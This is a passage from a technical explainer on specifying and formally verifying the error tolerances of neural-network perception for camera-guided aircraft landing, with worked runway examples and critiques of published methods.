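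For starting heights between 118 and 122 m, twelve rounds of refinement produced a contract that passed. The algorithm removed most conditions with ambient brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed some conditions with nearly normal brightness and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, where glare washed out the runway. At the same sun angles, it kept brightness of 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. A designer who set separate limits on brightness and sun angle would have missed both exceptions. As a check, Li and colleagues flew ten simulated approaches in the removed conditions, and eight left the boxes.

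For a wider starting set, with heights from 100 to 140 m, the algorithm found a counterexample instead. All 30 approaches simulated from the states and conditions it identified violated the requirement.

The correctness half of the AutoLand result is a proof, for a simple model of the aircraft without wind. The conformance half is statistical. Li and colleagues asked for 90% conformance, known to within ε = 1% with a chance δ = 0.1% of being wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, gives the number of samples:

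n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 34,500

They used 40,000 samples, and 92.4% of the estimates fell inside the contract. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, and they fitted this one to the same samples, so a rigorous figure would need a new set.

The safety theorem assumes that every estimate falls within the contract, so meeting it in 90% of frames is not enough. In 30 further approaches under the approved conditions, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or roughly 14 per approach. All 30 approaches still stayed in the boxes and only one left the computed set of reachable states, so the loop evidently tolerates brief violations, but the proof doesn't cover them. Thirty successes alone show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 10% of approaches fail, whereas the landing rules allow one failure in a million.

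### Running a contract backwards

A contract goes from the true state to the possible estimates. In flight the system has only the estimate, and needs the states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

Under the contract for the illustrative runway, an estimate of 3 m right of the centreline at 1,000 m means the aircraft is somewhere between 2 m left and 8 m right. The controller can act on the most dangerous of these positions.

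*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests this on simulated cars that keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead. Of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the correction made 33 safe and lengthened the drive by 2.8% on average. The paper attributes the other 12 failures to estimates that did not conform to the contract.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned the backward mapping directly. Their network takes an estimate and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. They used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad it had to locate by camera. The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box 10 cm square and 5 cm high; otherwise it moved and looked again. It landed safely in all ten runs. When it used the first estimate instead,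 it missed in nine of ten. The ellipsoids contain the true position only with high probability, whereas *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) derives sets certain to contain the pose of a simulated landing aircraft.

### Proving both halves on a simplified camera

Conformance is statistical in AutoLand because no one has an exact formula for the image a real camera produces. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) simplified the camera until such a formula existed. Their image is 16 × 16 pixels, each either black or white, and shows only the two side lines of the runway. They used geometry to calculate which pixels the lines cross, and wrote that calculation as a network of ReLUs with hand-set weights. They then joined this network to the one that flies the aircraft. The combined network maps the aircraft's position to a steering command, and an ordinary verifier can handle it.

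This network outputs a pitch rate rather than a pose, so the tolerance applies to the pitch-rate command. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible views into 4,096 small regions. They let the command differ by up to μ from its value at the centre of each region, and raised μ in steps as long as the model of the control loop avoided unsafe states. The largest μ that met this condition was 1.1. A verifier then checked that the real network's command stays within 1.1 of the centre value in each region, at an average of 76 seconds per region, or about 86 hours for all 4,096.

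This proves both halves within the model, without sampling. But the tolerance is generous, at a pitch rate of 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second. It was possible because the safety property ruled out only one extreme state (a pitch of 1 radian at a height of 200 m) and covered only the next 20 time steps, or two seconds. The image model has no noise, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry note that the computation required grows with the number of pixels. The method shows that a tolerance derived from the control loop can be turned into a property that a verifier can prove, though the illustrative runway would be less than a pixel wide at 16 × 16 pixels.

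### Computing requirements from a failure probability

A designer can also start from an acceptable probability of failure and work back to figures that describe the perception system. Write η for those figures, for example the standard deviation of the error, P_fail(η) for the probability that a run fails, and γ for the acceptable level. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, define the requirement as the set

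I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ}

The worked landing budget already gives one safe combination: at a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, a constant lateral camera error b can be as large as 5.7 m if the camera has no random error. A random error at touchdown with standard deviation σ combines with the 2.6 m from the other causes, and the aircraft keeps to the 16.8 m limit with the required probability if

b + 4.26 × √(2.6² + σ²) ≤ 16.8

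When σ = 1 m, b can be up to 4.9 m. When σ = 2 m, b can only be up to 2.8 m, and when σ = 3 m, no value of b is safe. The acceptable combinations of σ and b form a region within which the designer can trade one kind of error against the other.

Most control loops have no such formula, so P_fail has to come from simulation. Katz and colleagues demonstrated this on a pendulum that a controller keeps upright using camera estimates of its angle and speed. Testing 21 × 21 combinations of the two error levels with 10,000 runs each takes 4.4 million runs. Their method, smoothing bandits, needs fewer because it chooses the next combination after each run and counts each result partly towards neighbouring combinations. It found most of the safe set after 500 runs. It accepts a combination only if the failure probability is below γ with 95% confidence. They then applied the method to a camera system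 for avoiding other aircraft, where the parameters described the field of view and how detection falls off with range.

Those examples used γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. Without using neighbouring results, a combination needs 28 successful runs and no failures to pass at γ = 0.1. At one in a million, the level in the landing rules, it needs about three million. The resulting requirement also depends on how the simulator generates errors. In the pendulum example, errors are independent from one moment to the next and average zero, so the requirement doesn't cover a persistent error. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), which trains networks to avoid the errors that add most to the risk of collision, also assumes perception without memory, so it doesn't apply to systems that filter their estimates.

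### Errors that average out and errors that persist

Suppose a simple filter computes each new position as 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the latest estimate. If the errors of successive estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 2 m, the filtered error has a standard deviation of

2 × √(0.1 / 1.9) ≈ 0.46 m

If the error is a constant 2 m, the filtered error climbs to 1.8 m within 22 frames and then to the full 2 m. Real errors lie between this case and independent noise. The errors of Daedalean's network stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. If correlation decays exponentially at that rate, the filter reduces a 2 m error only to 1.6 m. A pass mark based on independent noise would be wrong by a factor of more than three.

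The control loop itself works in the same way. With one estimate per second, the autopilot that removes 20% of the offset each second reduces independent 2 m errors to a wander of about 0.7 m, but it does not reduce a constant error.

Some errors also persist across flights. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for approaches in the lowest visibility, replayed the same approaches through several position estimators. Repeated runs of one estimator on one approach gave closely grouped errors, but the errors grew at very different rates between airports. Such an error comes from the scene and the software, so it may well recur on the next landing at that airport.

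The methods for deriving a tolerance differ in how they handle persistent error. A contract allows any sequence of errors within its bounds, including one that stays at the edge throughout, so its proof covers persistent error automatically. The resulting tolerance is tight because the proof does not assume that errors average out. Falsification can test persistent errors if the search is set up to generate them. A requirement computed by simulation covers them only if the designer includes bias or correlation among the figures in η.

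Moving from one frame to a whole approach also weakens statistical claims. A minute at six frames per second has 360 frames. The usual way to be 95% sure that all 360 errors stay within their bounds is to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure equally among them, so each bound must hold with 99.986% probability. Setting such a bound from data without further assumptions takes at least 7,199 recorded approaches. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues avoid this division by treating each recorded run as a single sample. They give each region of the state space its own error bound and use these bounds to compute the reachable states. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than time-varying bounds did. They have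 not tried it on aircraft.

### Tolerances over successive frames

Whether one wrong estimate matters can depend on the estimates before and after it. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues worked out which sequences of estimates are safe for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. They left the network out of the analysis and used models of the controller and the aircraft to derive the weakest assumption, which is the least that any network must satisfy to keep the aircraft within 8 m of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. An earlier analysis, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), had tested TaxiNet in simulation against a requirement to stay within 1.5 m of the line.

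In the coarsest version, position and heading each have three ranges: left, centre and right. Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right. Of the nine possible estimates, only the three that make the controller turn left are safe. One of these wrongly places the aircraft at the centre, but the command is still correct. A tolerance derived this way depends on the controller's commands, so it can allow large errors while excluding small ones that change a command.

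The full assumption is a state machine that reads the estimates one by one and signals when a sequence becomes unsafe. It has 7 states in the coarsest version and 301 when position is divided into 101 ranges. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to estimate the probability that the real network would trigger the signal, and found that this probability tends to 1 as the run gets longer. This happens in any system with some chance of error at each step, so a probability in a specification needs a stated duration, such as one approach. Their estimate also assigns a fixed set of output probabilities to each true position, as does the earlier *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). An error that lasts for several seconds could make the real probabilities quite different.

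### Writing duration, dropouts and delay into the specification

A landing specification therefore needs one limit for persistent errors, a larger one for brief errors, and a duration that separates the two. It also has to cover frames without an estimate. In these frames the filter continues from the last known motion, so an error of 0.5 m/s in its sideways speed adds a metre of position error over two seconds. Leaving these frames out of the statistics would make the system look better than it is, because the runway tends to leave the image when the aircraft is in trouble.

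Delay causes guidance error whenever the aircraft manoeuvres. On a steady approach at 70 m/s, an estimate half a second old places the aircraft 35 m too far back and 1.8 m too high. These two errors cancel in vertical guidance because the old position lies on the same path. If the aircraft is drifting sideways at 2 m/s, the same delay also causes a lateral error of 1 m, which does not cancel. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), the camera's estimate of vertical speed lagged by 0.49 seconds, and correcting for this removed 91% of the variance in its error. An error bound learned at one delay may also fail at another. When Sun and colleagues let the quadcopter's camera images queue up, the share of true positions outside the ellipsoid rose from 0.19% to 11.05%.

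For the last part of the illustrative approach, a property that covers all of this could look as follows. Let e_cross be the difference between the latest unfiltered estimate and the aircraft's present lateral position, so that delay counts as error. Call the output good if |e_cross| ≤ 2 m and the image behind it is at most 0.3 seconds old. Then require

□ ( |e_cross| ≤ 5 m ∧ ( ¬good → ◇[0, 0.5 s] □[0, 3 s] good ) )

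Here □ means "at all times", ¬ means "not", → means "implies", and ◇[0, 0.5 s] means "at some moment in the next half second". The property requires that the error never exceed 5 m and that, whenever the output is not good, a good stretch of at least three seconds begin within half a second. Time after the start of the flare counts as good, so that the property has an end. For automated driving, *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) develops a richer logic that can also express where objects are in the image.

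These numbers are consistent with the earlier filter and budget. At six frames per second, the property allows three bad frames in a row, followed by at least 19 good ones. If every bad frame is 5 m off and every good one is 2 m off in the same direction, the filtered error peaks at 2.9 m, the upper end of the lateral tolerance.

Testing this property requires recorded or simulated image sequences, because a single image can't show how long an error lasts. Proofs about single images can still cover part of it. If a verifier proves that the error at the moment of exposure is at most 2 m for every image in a set, then an approach made up only of these images meets the accuracy limits, apart from the error added by the aircraft's movement during the delay. The age of the estimates depends on the camera and the computer, and must be established separately.

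## Choosing the images covered and the reference output

Two properties with the same tolerance can guarantee very different things if their input sets or reference outputs differ.

### Accuracy and stability

Let x₀ be a clean image, X a set of changed versions of it, and y the true coordinate of a runway corner, which for now stays in the same place. Accuracy means that the output stays close to the truth:

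|f(x) − y| ≤ T for every x in X

Stability means that it stays close to the output on the clean image:

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ S for every x in X

Suppose a network places the near corners of the illustrative runway 6 pixels too far right and the far corners 1.5 pixels too far right. The corners would appear in exactly those positions if the aircraft were 2 m further left, so PnP puts the aircraft 2 m left of its true position. This error equals the whole lateral tolerance in the worked touchdown budget. A verifier can still prove stability with S = 0.1 if noise never moves the predicted corners by more than 0.1 pixels. A network that returned the same coordinates for every image would also be perfectly stable.

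Stability gives accuracy only if the error on the clean image and the permitted change fit within one tolerance:

|f(x₀) − y| + S ≤ T

With a tolerance of 2 pixels and a clean error of 0.8 pixels, the output may move by 1.2 pixels. On an image with a clean error of 1.9 pixels, it may move by only 0.1 pixels, so S has to be set separately for each image.

The sum is also stricter than necessary because it ignores direction. If the clean output is 1.5 pixels too far right, the output can move another 0.5 pixels to the right but 3.5 pixels to the left before it leaves the tolerance. Checking directly that the output stays between y − 2 and y + 2 avoids this extra strictness and takes a verifier no more computation. However, this check needs an accurate label, since a survey error of one metre at the threshold would exceed the entire tolerance.

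Accuracy implies a weak form of stability, because two outputs within T of the same true value differ by at most 2T. If the filter or autopilot needs less jitter than that, the specification should include both accuracy and stability. Stability alone is mainly useful when the true value is not known accurately, as on Daedalean's test flights.

### Image changes that leave the runway in place

Sensor noise, brightness and contrast change the pixel values but not the position of the runway, so the reference stays fixed. The usual noise set lets every pixel vary independently within a small bound. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, argue that this is the wrong description of realistic disturbances, because light and weather change neighbouring pixels together. They use blends of images instead. Given a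 clean image x₀ and changed versions x₁ to xₙ, the input set is their convex hull:

X = {α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ : every αᵢ ≥ 0 and the αᵢ sum to 1}

If a copy of a clean image is brighter by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 and no pixel saturates, the blends of the two images are exactly the brightness increases between 0 and 0.1. An independent-noise set would need a bound of 0.1 to contain these blends, 50 times the 0.002 of the earlier example. It would also contain many images that no change of lighting produces, because it has one degree of freedom for every pixel, whereas the blend set has only one in total. Blends also capture contrast changes exactly and, according to Luo and colleagues, approximate colour shifts reasonably well. The designer chooses the changed images, which can come from a simulator or an image-generating network. Luo and colleagues applied the method to a network that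 finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft, and they list weather, motion blur and dust on the lens among the disturbances the method can model.

Blending a clear image with a foggy one is only a rough model of lighter fog. In the standard model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose dense fog leaves 25% of the contrast at the near edge of the illustrative runway, 1,000 m away. At the far edge, 4,000 m away, it leaves 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images has 62.5% of the contrast at the near edge and 50% at the far edge, but real fog that left 62.5% at the near edge would leave only 15% at the far edge. The blend gives the far corners more than three times the contrast they would have in real fog, so a proof over blends does not cover real fog of intermediate density. Adding images with several densities of fog reduces this mismatch.

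Every image in a blend must show the runway in the same place. If the camera moves between two images and the runway's near edge shifts by 10 pixels, blending them gives two faint edges rather than one edge halfway between them, and no corner position is correct for the blended image.

### A reference that moves with the camera

When the camera moves, the correct coordinates change. The table gives the changes for the illustrative runway.

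| Change | Near corners | Far corners |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, brightness, contrast, blends of one view | 0 | 0 |
| Camera 1 m to the right | 3 pixels left | 0.75 pixels left |
| Camera 1 m up | 3 pixels down | 0.75 pixels down |
| Camera 10 m forward | 2.1 pixels down, 0.7 outward | 0.1 pixels down, less than 0.1 outward |
| Heading 0.1° to the right | 5.2 pixels left | 5.2 pixels left |
| Roll of 1° | 3.8 pixels around the image centre | 0.9 pixels around the image centre |

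A turn of one degree moves the whole runway by about 52 pixels. If a specification required the output to stay within 2 pixels of its original value during this turn, a perfect network would fail and a network with a constant output would pass.

Write κ for the movement of the camera (three distances and three angles), B for the set of movements to cover, x_κ for the image after the movement, and yᵢ(κ) for the new true position of corner i. The property is then

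fᵢ(x_κ) − yᵢ(κ) lies in T for every κ in B and every corner i.

For a network that outputs the pose directly, the reference is the original pose changed by κ.

Widening a fixed tolerance, instead of moving it with the true corner, would also accept outputs far from the truth. Suppose B contains camera movements of up to 1 m left or right, which move the near corners by up to 3 pixels. A fixed tolerance would have to grow from 2 to 5 pixels to accept every output that the moving one accepts. But when the camera is 1 m to the right and the true corner has moved 3 pixels left, the wider tolerance also accepts an output 5 pixels right of the corner's starting point. This output is 8 pixels from the truth, equivalent to a lateral error of 2.7 m.

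The new corner positions follow from geometry. The textbook chapter *Homographies* gives two cases in which a simple formula, called a homography, relates the points of two views: the scene is flat, or the camera only rotates. A runway is nearly flat, so both cases apply to it. In matrix form, the homography is

H(κ) = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

where K contains the focal length and image centre, R and t are the rotation and translation of the camera, and n and d describe the plane of the ground as seen from the first position. Multiplying a corner's old coordinates (u, v, 1) by H(κ) and dividing by the third number of the result gives yᵢ(κ).

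For the level camera at 68 m, a sideways movement of s metres reduces this to

u′ = u − s × v / 68, v′ = v

where v is the number of rows below the horizon. The near corners are at v = 204 and move by 3 pixels per metre, and the far corners at v = 51 move by 0.75, as in the table.

### Verifying a network under camera movement

The same formula gives the changed image, because each pixel of the new image shows a point whose position in the old image is known. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, used this to prove properties of networks under camera movement. They work at Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, and at the verification company Safe Intelligence. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, did the same for rotating,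 scaling, shearing and shifting an image, none of which reproduces a change of perspective.

As the camera moves, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. The method encloses this curve between straight lines that a verifier can process. It first fits a line to sample points, but the curve may cross this line between the points. It then uses a limit on the slope to bound how far the curve could cross. Suppose the curve crosses the line by 0.01 at one sample and by 0.03 at the next, one degree away, and the gap between curve and line changes by at most 0.1 per degree. Between the samples, the curve then crosses by at most (0.01 + 0.03)/2 + 0.1/2 = 0.07. Moving the line by 0.07 makes it a true bound, and splitting the interval gives a tighter one. On rotations within the image plane, which both methods can handle, Durand and colleagues' method was up to 89% faster than Batten and colleagues'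 method, with bounds up to 7% tighter.

Their landing example is a network, trained on LARD images, that detects whether a runway is visible to help the pilot decide whether to continue or go around. They could certify only 16% of the test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft at 70 m/s covers 10 cm in about 1.4 milliseconds, so even the certified images cover very little of the flight between two frames. The network may still be correct for every real 10 cm movement on some of the other 84%, because the lines bound each pixel separately and so also admit pictures that no camera movement produces. The network was not trained for robustness, which probably contributed to the low figures.

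In their CVPR abstract, Durand and colleagues describe their work as the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under three-dimensional perturbations. They verified a yes-or-no answer, which should stay the same while the runway is in view, so a fixed reference was right. They did not verify coordinates, but their approach could probably extend to them because their bounds keep the camera movement as a variable. For sideways movement, the reference u − s × v/68 is a linear function of that variable, so a verifier could subtract it from the network's output.

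Two limitations matter for landing. For translations, the formula treats everything in the picture as lying flat on the ground. The roof of a 10 m building beside the threshold appears at row 174, so the formula moves it by 2.56 pixels per metre of sideways movement, when it should move by 3. Rotation has no such error, because it shifts points by an amount that does not depend on their distance, but it brings into view scenery outside the original picture. Durand and colleagues usually filled this part with black. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, they certified 34% of a standard set of small photographs with black filling and 42% when the filling repeated part of the image. A landing network that works on a crop can avoid the problem, since the full camera frame usually contains the missing pixels.

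### What lies between the sampled pictures

Each input set described so far is built around one image. Properties defined on such sets are called local, and their proofs cover only a small part of a landing approach.

Suppose the edge of the illustrative runway is a sharp boundary between grass of brightness 0.3 and a white line of brightness 0.8. A pixel on this boundary changes by 0.5 when the edge moves by a full pixel, so it changes by 0.002 when the edge moves by 0.004 pixels. At the near edge, this happens when the aircraft moves only 1.3 mm sideways. A proof for noise of up to 0.002 therefore covers at most the views from within about 1.3 mm to either side. Covering a window 20 m wide at one distance, height and orientation would take about 7,500 pictures. Covering 20 m of height as well would take 56 million.

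Proofs under camera movement need fewer pictures. If each proof covered a square 10 cm wide, 40,000 pictures would cover the same window, still at a single distance and orientation. By comparison, the LARD test set has about 28 views of each runway.

For pictures between the sampled ones, a set of local proofs supports only a statistical claim. As with a claim based on tests, the sample must be drawn independently from real operations. Even if a verifier succeeded around all 500 pictures in such a sample, it could still fail around up to 0.6% of all pictures at 95% confidence, and these could all come from one airport.

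### Bounding the pose error over a region

A region-wide property closes these gaps by starting from poses instead of pictures. Let P be a region of poses, I(p) the image that a geometric model of the camera and runway generates for pose p, and g a network that outputs a pose. The property is

‖g(I(p)) − p‖ ≤ E for every p in P.

In earlier work, Santa Cruz and Shoukry proved a region-wide property for their steering network. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) applied the same camera model to an estimator that outputs position and pitch. The reference output is the pose that generated the image, so it changes automatically with the image.

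The guarantee comes from a filter with hand-set weights rather than a trained network. Before flight, software divides the possible states of the aircraft into small regions and computes which pixels the runway's side lines could occupy for each region. In flight, it blanks all other pixels and checks whether the remaining ones form a line at an angle and position possible for that region. The region that passes gives a set of possible states. A network trained in the usual way then estimates the state from the cleaned image. If the estimate is outside the set, the software replaces it with the centre of the set.

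The error is then at most 4Lδ, where δ is the radius of a region, measured by the image positions of a side line's two ends, and L is the largest change in state that a unit change in these positions can represent. Santa Cruz and Shoukry do not give a value for L. On the illustrative runway, moving 4.6 m along the approach shifts the ends of a side line by a combined distance of one pixel, so L is at least 4.6 m per pixel. Even with regions one pixel in radius, the bound would be at least 18 m.

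They tested the filter on a model runway 0.2 m wide and 0.3 m long, using an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. The camera produced black-and-white images of 640 × 480 pixels. They kept the lateral position fixed and divided a range of 0.2 m in height, 0.2 m in distance and 0.2 radians in pitch into 27 regions, which took about nine hours to prepare. They report errors for two of the 1,320 recorded images, 0.078 and 0.045, in a measure that mixes metres and radians. If the larger error were entirely in position, it would correspond to about 17 m on a runway 45 m wide.

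The proof assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway, which rules out airports with parallel runways. It also assumes that no noise touches the pixels the side lines could occupy in the correct region. A shadow or a vehicle across the runway's edge would break this assumption.

### A pose network with a certified error bound

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, certify the trained network itself. Their model draws the threshold stripes and runway number as 19 polygons, again in black and white at 640 × 480 pixels. They train a network to recover the pose from these images, then test it on a regular grid of poses 50 mm and 5 degrees apart. The bound for every pose in the region, including those between grid points, is

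E = (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

where ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the largest distance between two poses with identical images. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ how fast the network's output changes with the image. Any pose is within η of a grid pose, so its image and the network's output can differ only by a limited amount from those tested there.

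For the runway markings, scaled down to 0.3 × 0.1 m and seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, the grid has 5.8 million poses. The largest position error on it is 1,963 mm and L₁L₂ is 0.398. With δ taken as zero, the certified bound is

50 × (0.398 + 1) + 1,963 = 2,033 mm

The corresponding bound on rotation is 31.45 degrees. These bounds are too loose to be useful. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of the region would be off by at most 1.64 m in straight-line distance and 20 degrees in rotation. The bounds are loose mainly because the network performs very badly at its worst pose, although its median errors on 10,000 random grid poses were 128 mm and 2.5 degrees. The grid spacing adds only 70 mm. The most accurate classical method in the comparison, which matched parts of the markings and solved for the pose, had a median position error of 23 mm but gave a usable pose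 for only 89% of the images.

The argument that extends the result from the grid points to the poses between them also has weaknesses. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to zero because no two grid poses gave the same image, but poses between the grid points can share an image, since a camera with finitely many pixels cannot register every tiny movement. They also set L₁ to 1. Strictly, no finite value is correct for a black-and-white image, because an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel. Even as a rough limit for a whole grid step, 1 is too small, because it implies that a rotation of 5 degrees changes at most 25 pixels. If the markings rotate by 5 degrees within the image at a distance of 1.2 m, their ends move by almost 6 pixels, and far more than 25 pixels change. The result is therefore better read as a very thorough grid test than as a proof for every pose between the grid points.

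The guarantee also requires the markings to be fully visible and the number of wrong pixels to stay within a stated limit. The wrong pixels can be clustered, as they are in real sensors, but a large obstruction or an overall change in lighting would exceed the limit.

*Perception with Guarantees* bounds the pose without a trained pose network. It divides the region of poses into boxes and computes before the flight which pixels the markings could occupy from each box. It then discards the boxes that are inconsistent with the camera image and narrows the rest using the positions of the markings' corners. In a simulated landing with 200 × 200 pixel images, the remaining set contained the true pose in all 100 tests and took up 0.16% to 0.64% of the region's volume on average, depending on the markings used. Because the volume has six dimensions, even 0.16% leaves each range at 34% of its original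 width if all six shrink equally. The calculation took two to three seconds per image, during which an aircraft at 70 m/s flies about 150 to 200 m.

All these region-wide guarantees apply to black-and-white images of flat lines or markings, so they leave out the terrain, haze and worn paint of a real approach. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on every image that a camera could take from a continuous range of positions in a Gaussian splat scene, a three-dimensional reconstruction made of many small, soft-edged blobs. With such a reconstruction of an airport, a region-wide proof could include trees and buildings, though only as accurately as the reconstruction reproduces them.

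## Converting a pose tolerance into keypoint tolerances

The touchdown budget leaves the camera about 2 m of lateral error, but a corner network's errors are measured in pixels. To check the network against the 2 m limit, a designer has to work backwards through PnP to find the corner errors that keep the pose within tolerance.

### How far the pose moves when a corner moves

Write G(q, y) for the total squared mismatch that PnP minimises, where q holds the six pose numbers and y the eight corner coordinates. At the minimum, the slope of G is zero in every pose direction. When the coordinates change by a small amount δy, the minimum moves by some δq, and the slope has to be zero at the new pose too. To first order,

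G_qq δq + G_qy δy = 0

where G_qq contains the second derivatives of G with respect to the pose, and G_qy the mixed derivatives. Solving for the pose error gives a linear map:

δq = M δy, with M = −G_qq⁻¹ G_qy

Each entry of M is the change in one pose component per pixel of error in one coordinate.

The implicit function theorem justifies this step if G_qq is invertible. *End-to-End Learnable Geometric Vision by Backpropagating PnP Optimization* (2019) uses the theorem to differentiate the PnP solution when training networks. Luo and colleagues derive the same map through sensitivity analysis, the study of how the solution of an optimisation problem changes with its inputs.

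If the corners fit the pose exactly before the change, the map simplifies to M = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, where J contains the derivatives of the projected corners with respect to the pose. A tolerance measured from the truth can use this form, because the true corners fit the true pose exactly. *Linear-Covariance Loss for End-to-End Learning of 6D Pose Estimation* (2023) also linearises PnP at the true pose. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) uses the weighted form (JᵀWJ)⁻¹JᵀW, where W holds the corner weights.

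A pose tolerance with a limit on each component is a list of linear inequalities, P δq ≤ b. Substituting the map gives

P M δy ≤ b

These inequalities describe a polytope, a region with flat faces, in the space of corner errors. It contains every combination of errors that the linear map turns into an acceptable pose.

### Two errors on the illustrative runway

Suppose the network places both near corners a pixels too far right and both far corners b pixels too far right. A pose that is e metres too far left accounts for 3e pixels at the near corners and 0.75e at the far ones. A heading error moves all four corners by the same number of pixels, h. So a = 3e + h and b = 0.75e + h, which gives

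e = (a − b) / 2.25 metres, h = (4b − a) / 3 pixels

If the pose tolerance is 2 m laterally and 1 degree in heading, and 1 degree equals 52 pixels, the permitted errors satisfy |a − b| ≤ 4.5 and |4b − a| ≤ 157. These limits enclose a long, thin parallelogram with an area of 942 square pixels. Shifting all four corners 50 pixels right is within the limits, because PnP converts the whole shift into a heading error and the lateral error is zero, but shifting the near corners 3 pixels right and the far corners 3 pixels left is not, because it produces a lateral error of 2.7 m.

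The conversion changes quickly with distance. For a runway of length L and a camera d metres from the threshold, a lateral error e corresponds to a difference of

a − b = e f L / (d (d + L))

| Distance to threshold | Difference a − b for 2 m of lateral error | Along-track error per pixel of near-edge width |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 10.3 pixels | 1.9 m |
| 1,000 m | 4.5 pixels | 7.4 m |
| 2,000 m | 1.8 pixels | 30 m |
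| 3,000 m | 1.0 pixel | 67 m |

The last column follows from the slope of the width formula for the near edge, d²/(f W) metres per pixel, where W is the runway's width.

A lateral limit that widens with distance helps, but not enough to keep the pixel tolerance constant. The illustrative perception contract allowed 1 m plus 0.4% of the distance, which is 5 m at 1,000 m, or 11 pixels of difference. Extended to 3,000 m, it would allow 13 m, or 6.5 pixels of difference.

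In Daedalean's resized crop, the 4.5 camera pixels at 1,000 m would shrink to 1.4.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* reports that, on 1,000 LARD images, PnP had a median position error of about 70 m even with the labelled corners as input, and about 201 m with corners from a network. The along-track figures help to explain the 70 m error. It was 2.2% of the distance, which suggests a typical range of about 3 km. At that range, 70 m corresponds to roughly one pixel of near-edge width on the illustrative runway, so small inaccuracies in the labels or the camera model could produce it. The paper counted a pose as unsafe only if its error exceeded 1,000 m, a threshold that catches gross failures but is far too loose to check a 2 m budget.

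### Fitting independent tolerances inside the polytope

Luo and colleagues give every coordinate its own tolerance because the verifiers available to them could not check a joint limit on several keypoints. These tolerances form a box centred on zero error, and the whole box must fit inside the polytope.

Write δₖ for the tolerance on coordinate k, δ for the list of all n tolerances, and A for the matrix P M. Over a box, a linear function is largest when every error is at its limit and has the same sign as its coefficient. The box therefore fits exactly when |A| δ ≤ b, where |A| is A with every entry made positive. Luo and colleagues choose among the boxes that fit by solving

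maximise w₁ (δ₁ δ₂ … δₙ) + w₂ Δ

subject to κ |A| δ ≤ b, and δₖ ≥ Δ for every k

The product measures the volume of the box. The second term favors a large Δ, the smallest tolerance, so that the box does not gain volume by giving one keypoint a very small tolerance. Luo and colleagues set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 5, and restrict the tolerances to whole pixels. The safety factor κ shrinks the box to allow for error in the linear map. A κ of 2 halves every tolerance, apart from rounding.

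For the two errors on the illustrative runway, with κ = 1 and fractions of a pixel allowed, the tolerances on a and b can total at most 4.5 pixels. Their product is largest when both are 2.25 pixels. The heading limit doesn't restrict them further, because errors this small cause at most 3.75 pixels of heading error. The resulting box covers 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20 square pixels, about 2% of the permitted area.

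Most of the lost area consists of large shifts common to all four corners. A box cannot allow these without also allowing the opposite shifts that cause lateral error. The share the box covers depends strongly on the heading limit. If the limit were 0.1 degrees instead of 1, the best box would be the same but would cover about 21%.

When a single pose limit restricts the box, maximising the volume gives each coordinate an equal share of that limit. Here a and b each use 1 m of the 2 m limit. A coordinate with little influence on the pose therefore gets a wide tolerance. However, a smaller box is sometimes more useful. For example, tolerances of 3.5 pixels for a and 1 pixel for b also satisfy the limit, and may be easier to prove if the network is more accurate at the far corners.

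At 3,000 m, the best box allows half a pixel each way. Rounded down to whole pixels, that leaves no tolerance at all.

### Vertical errors and unknown roll

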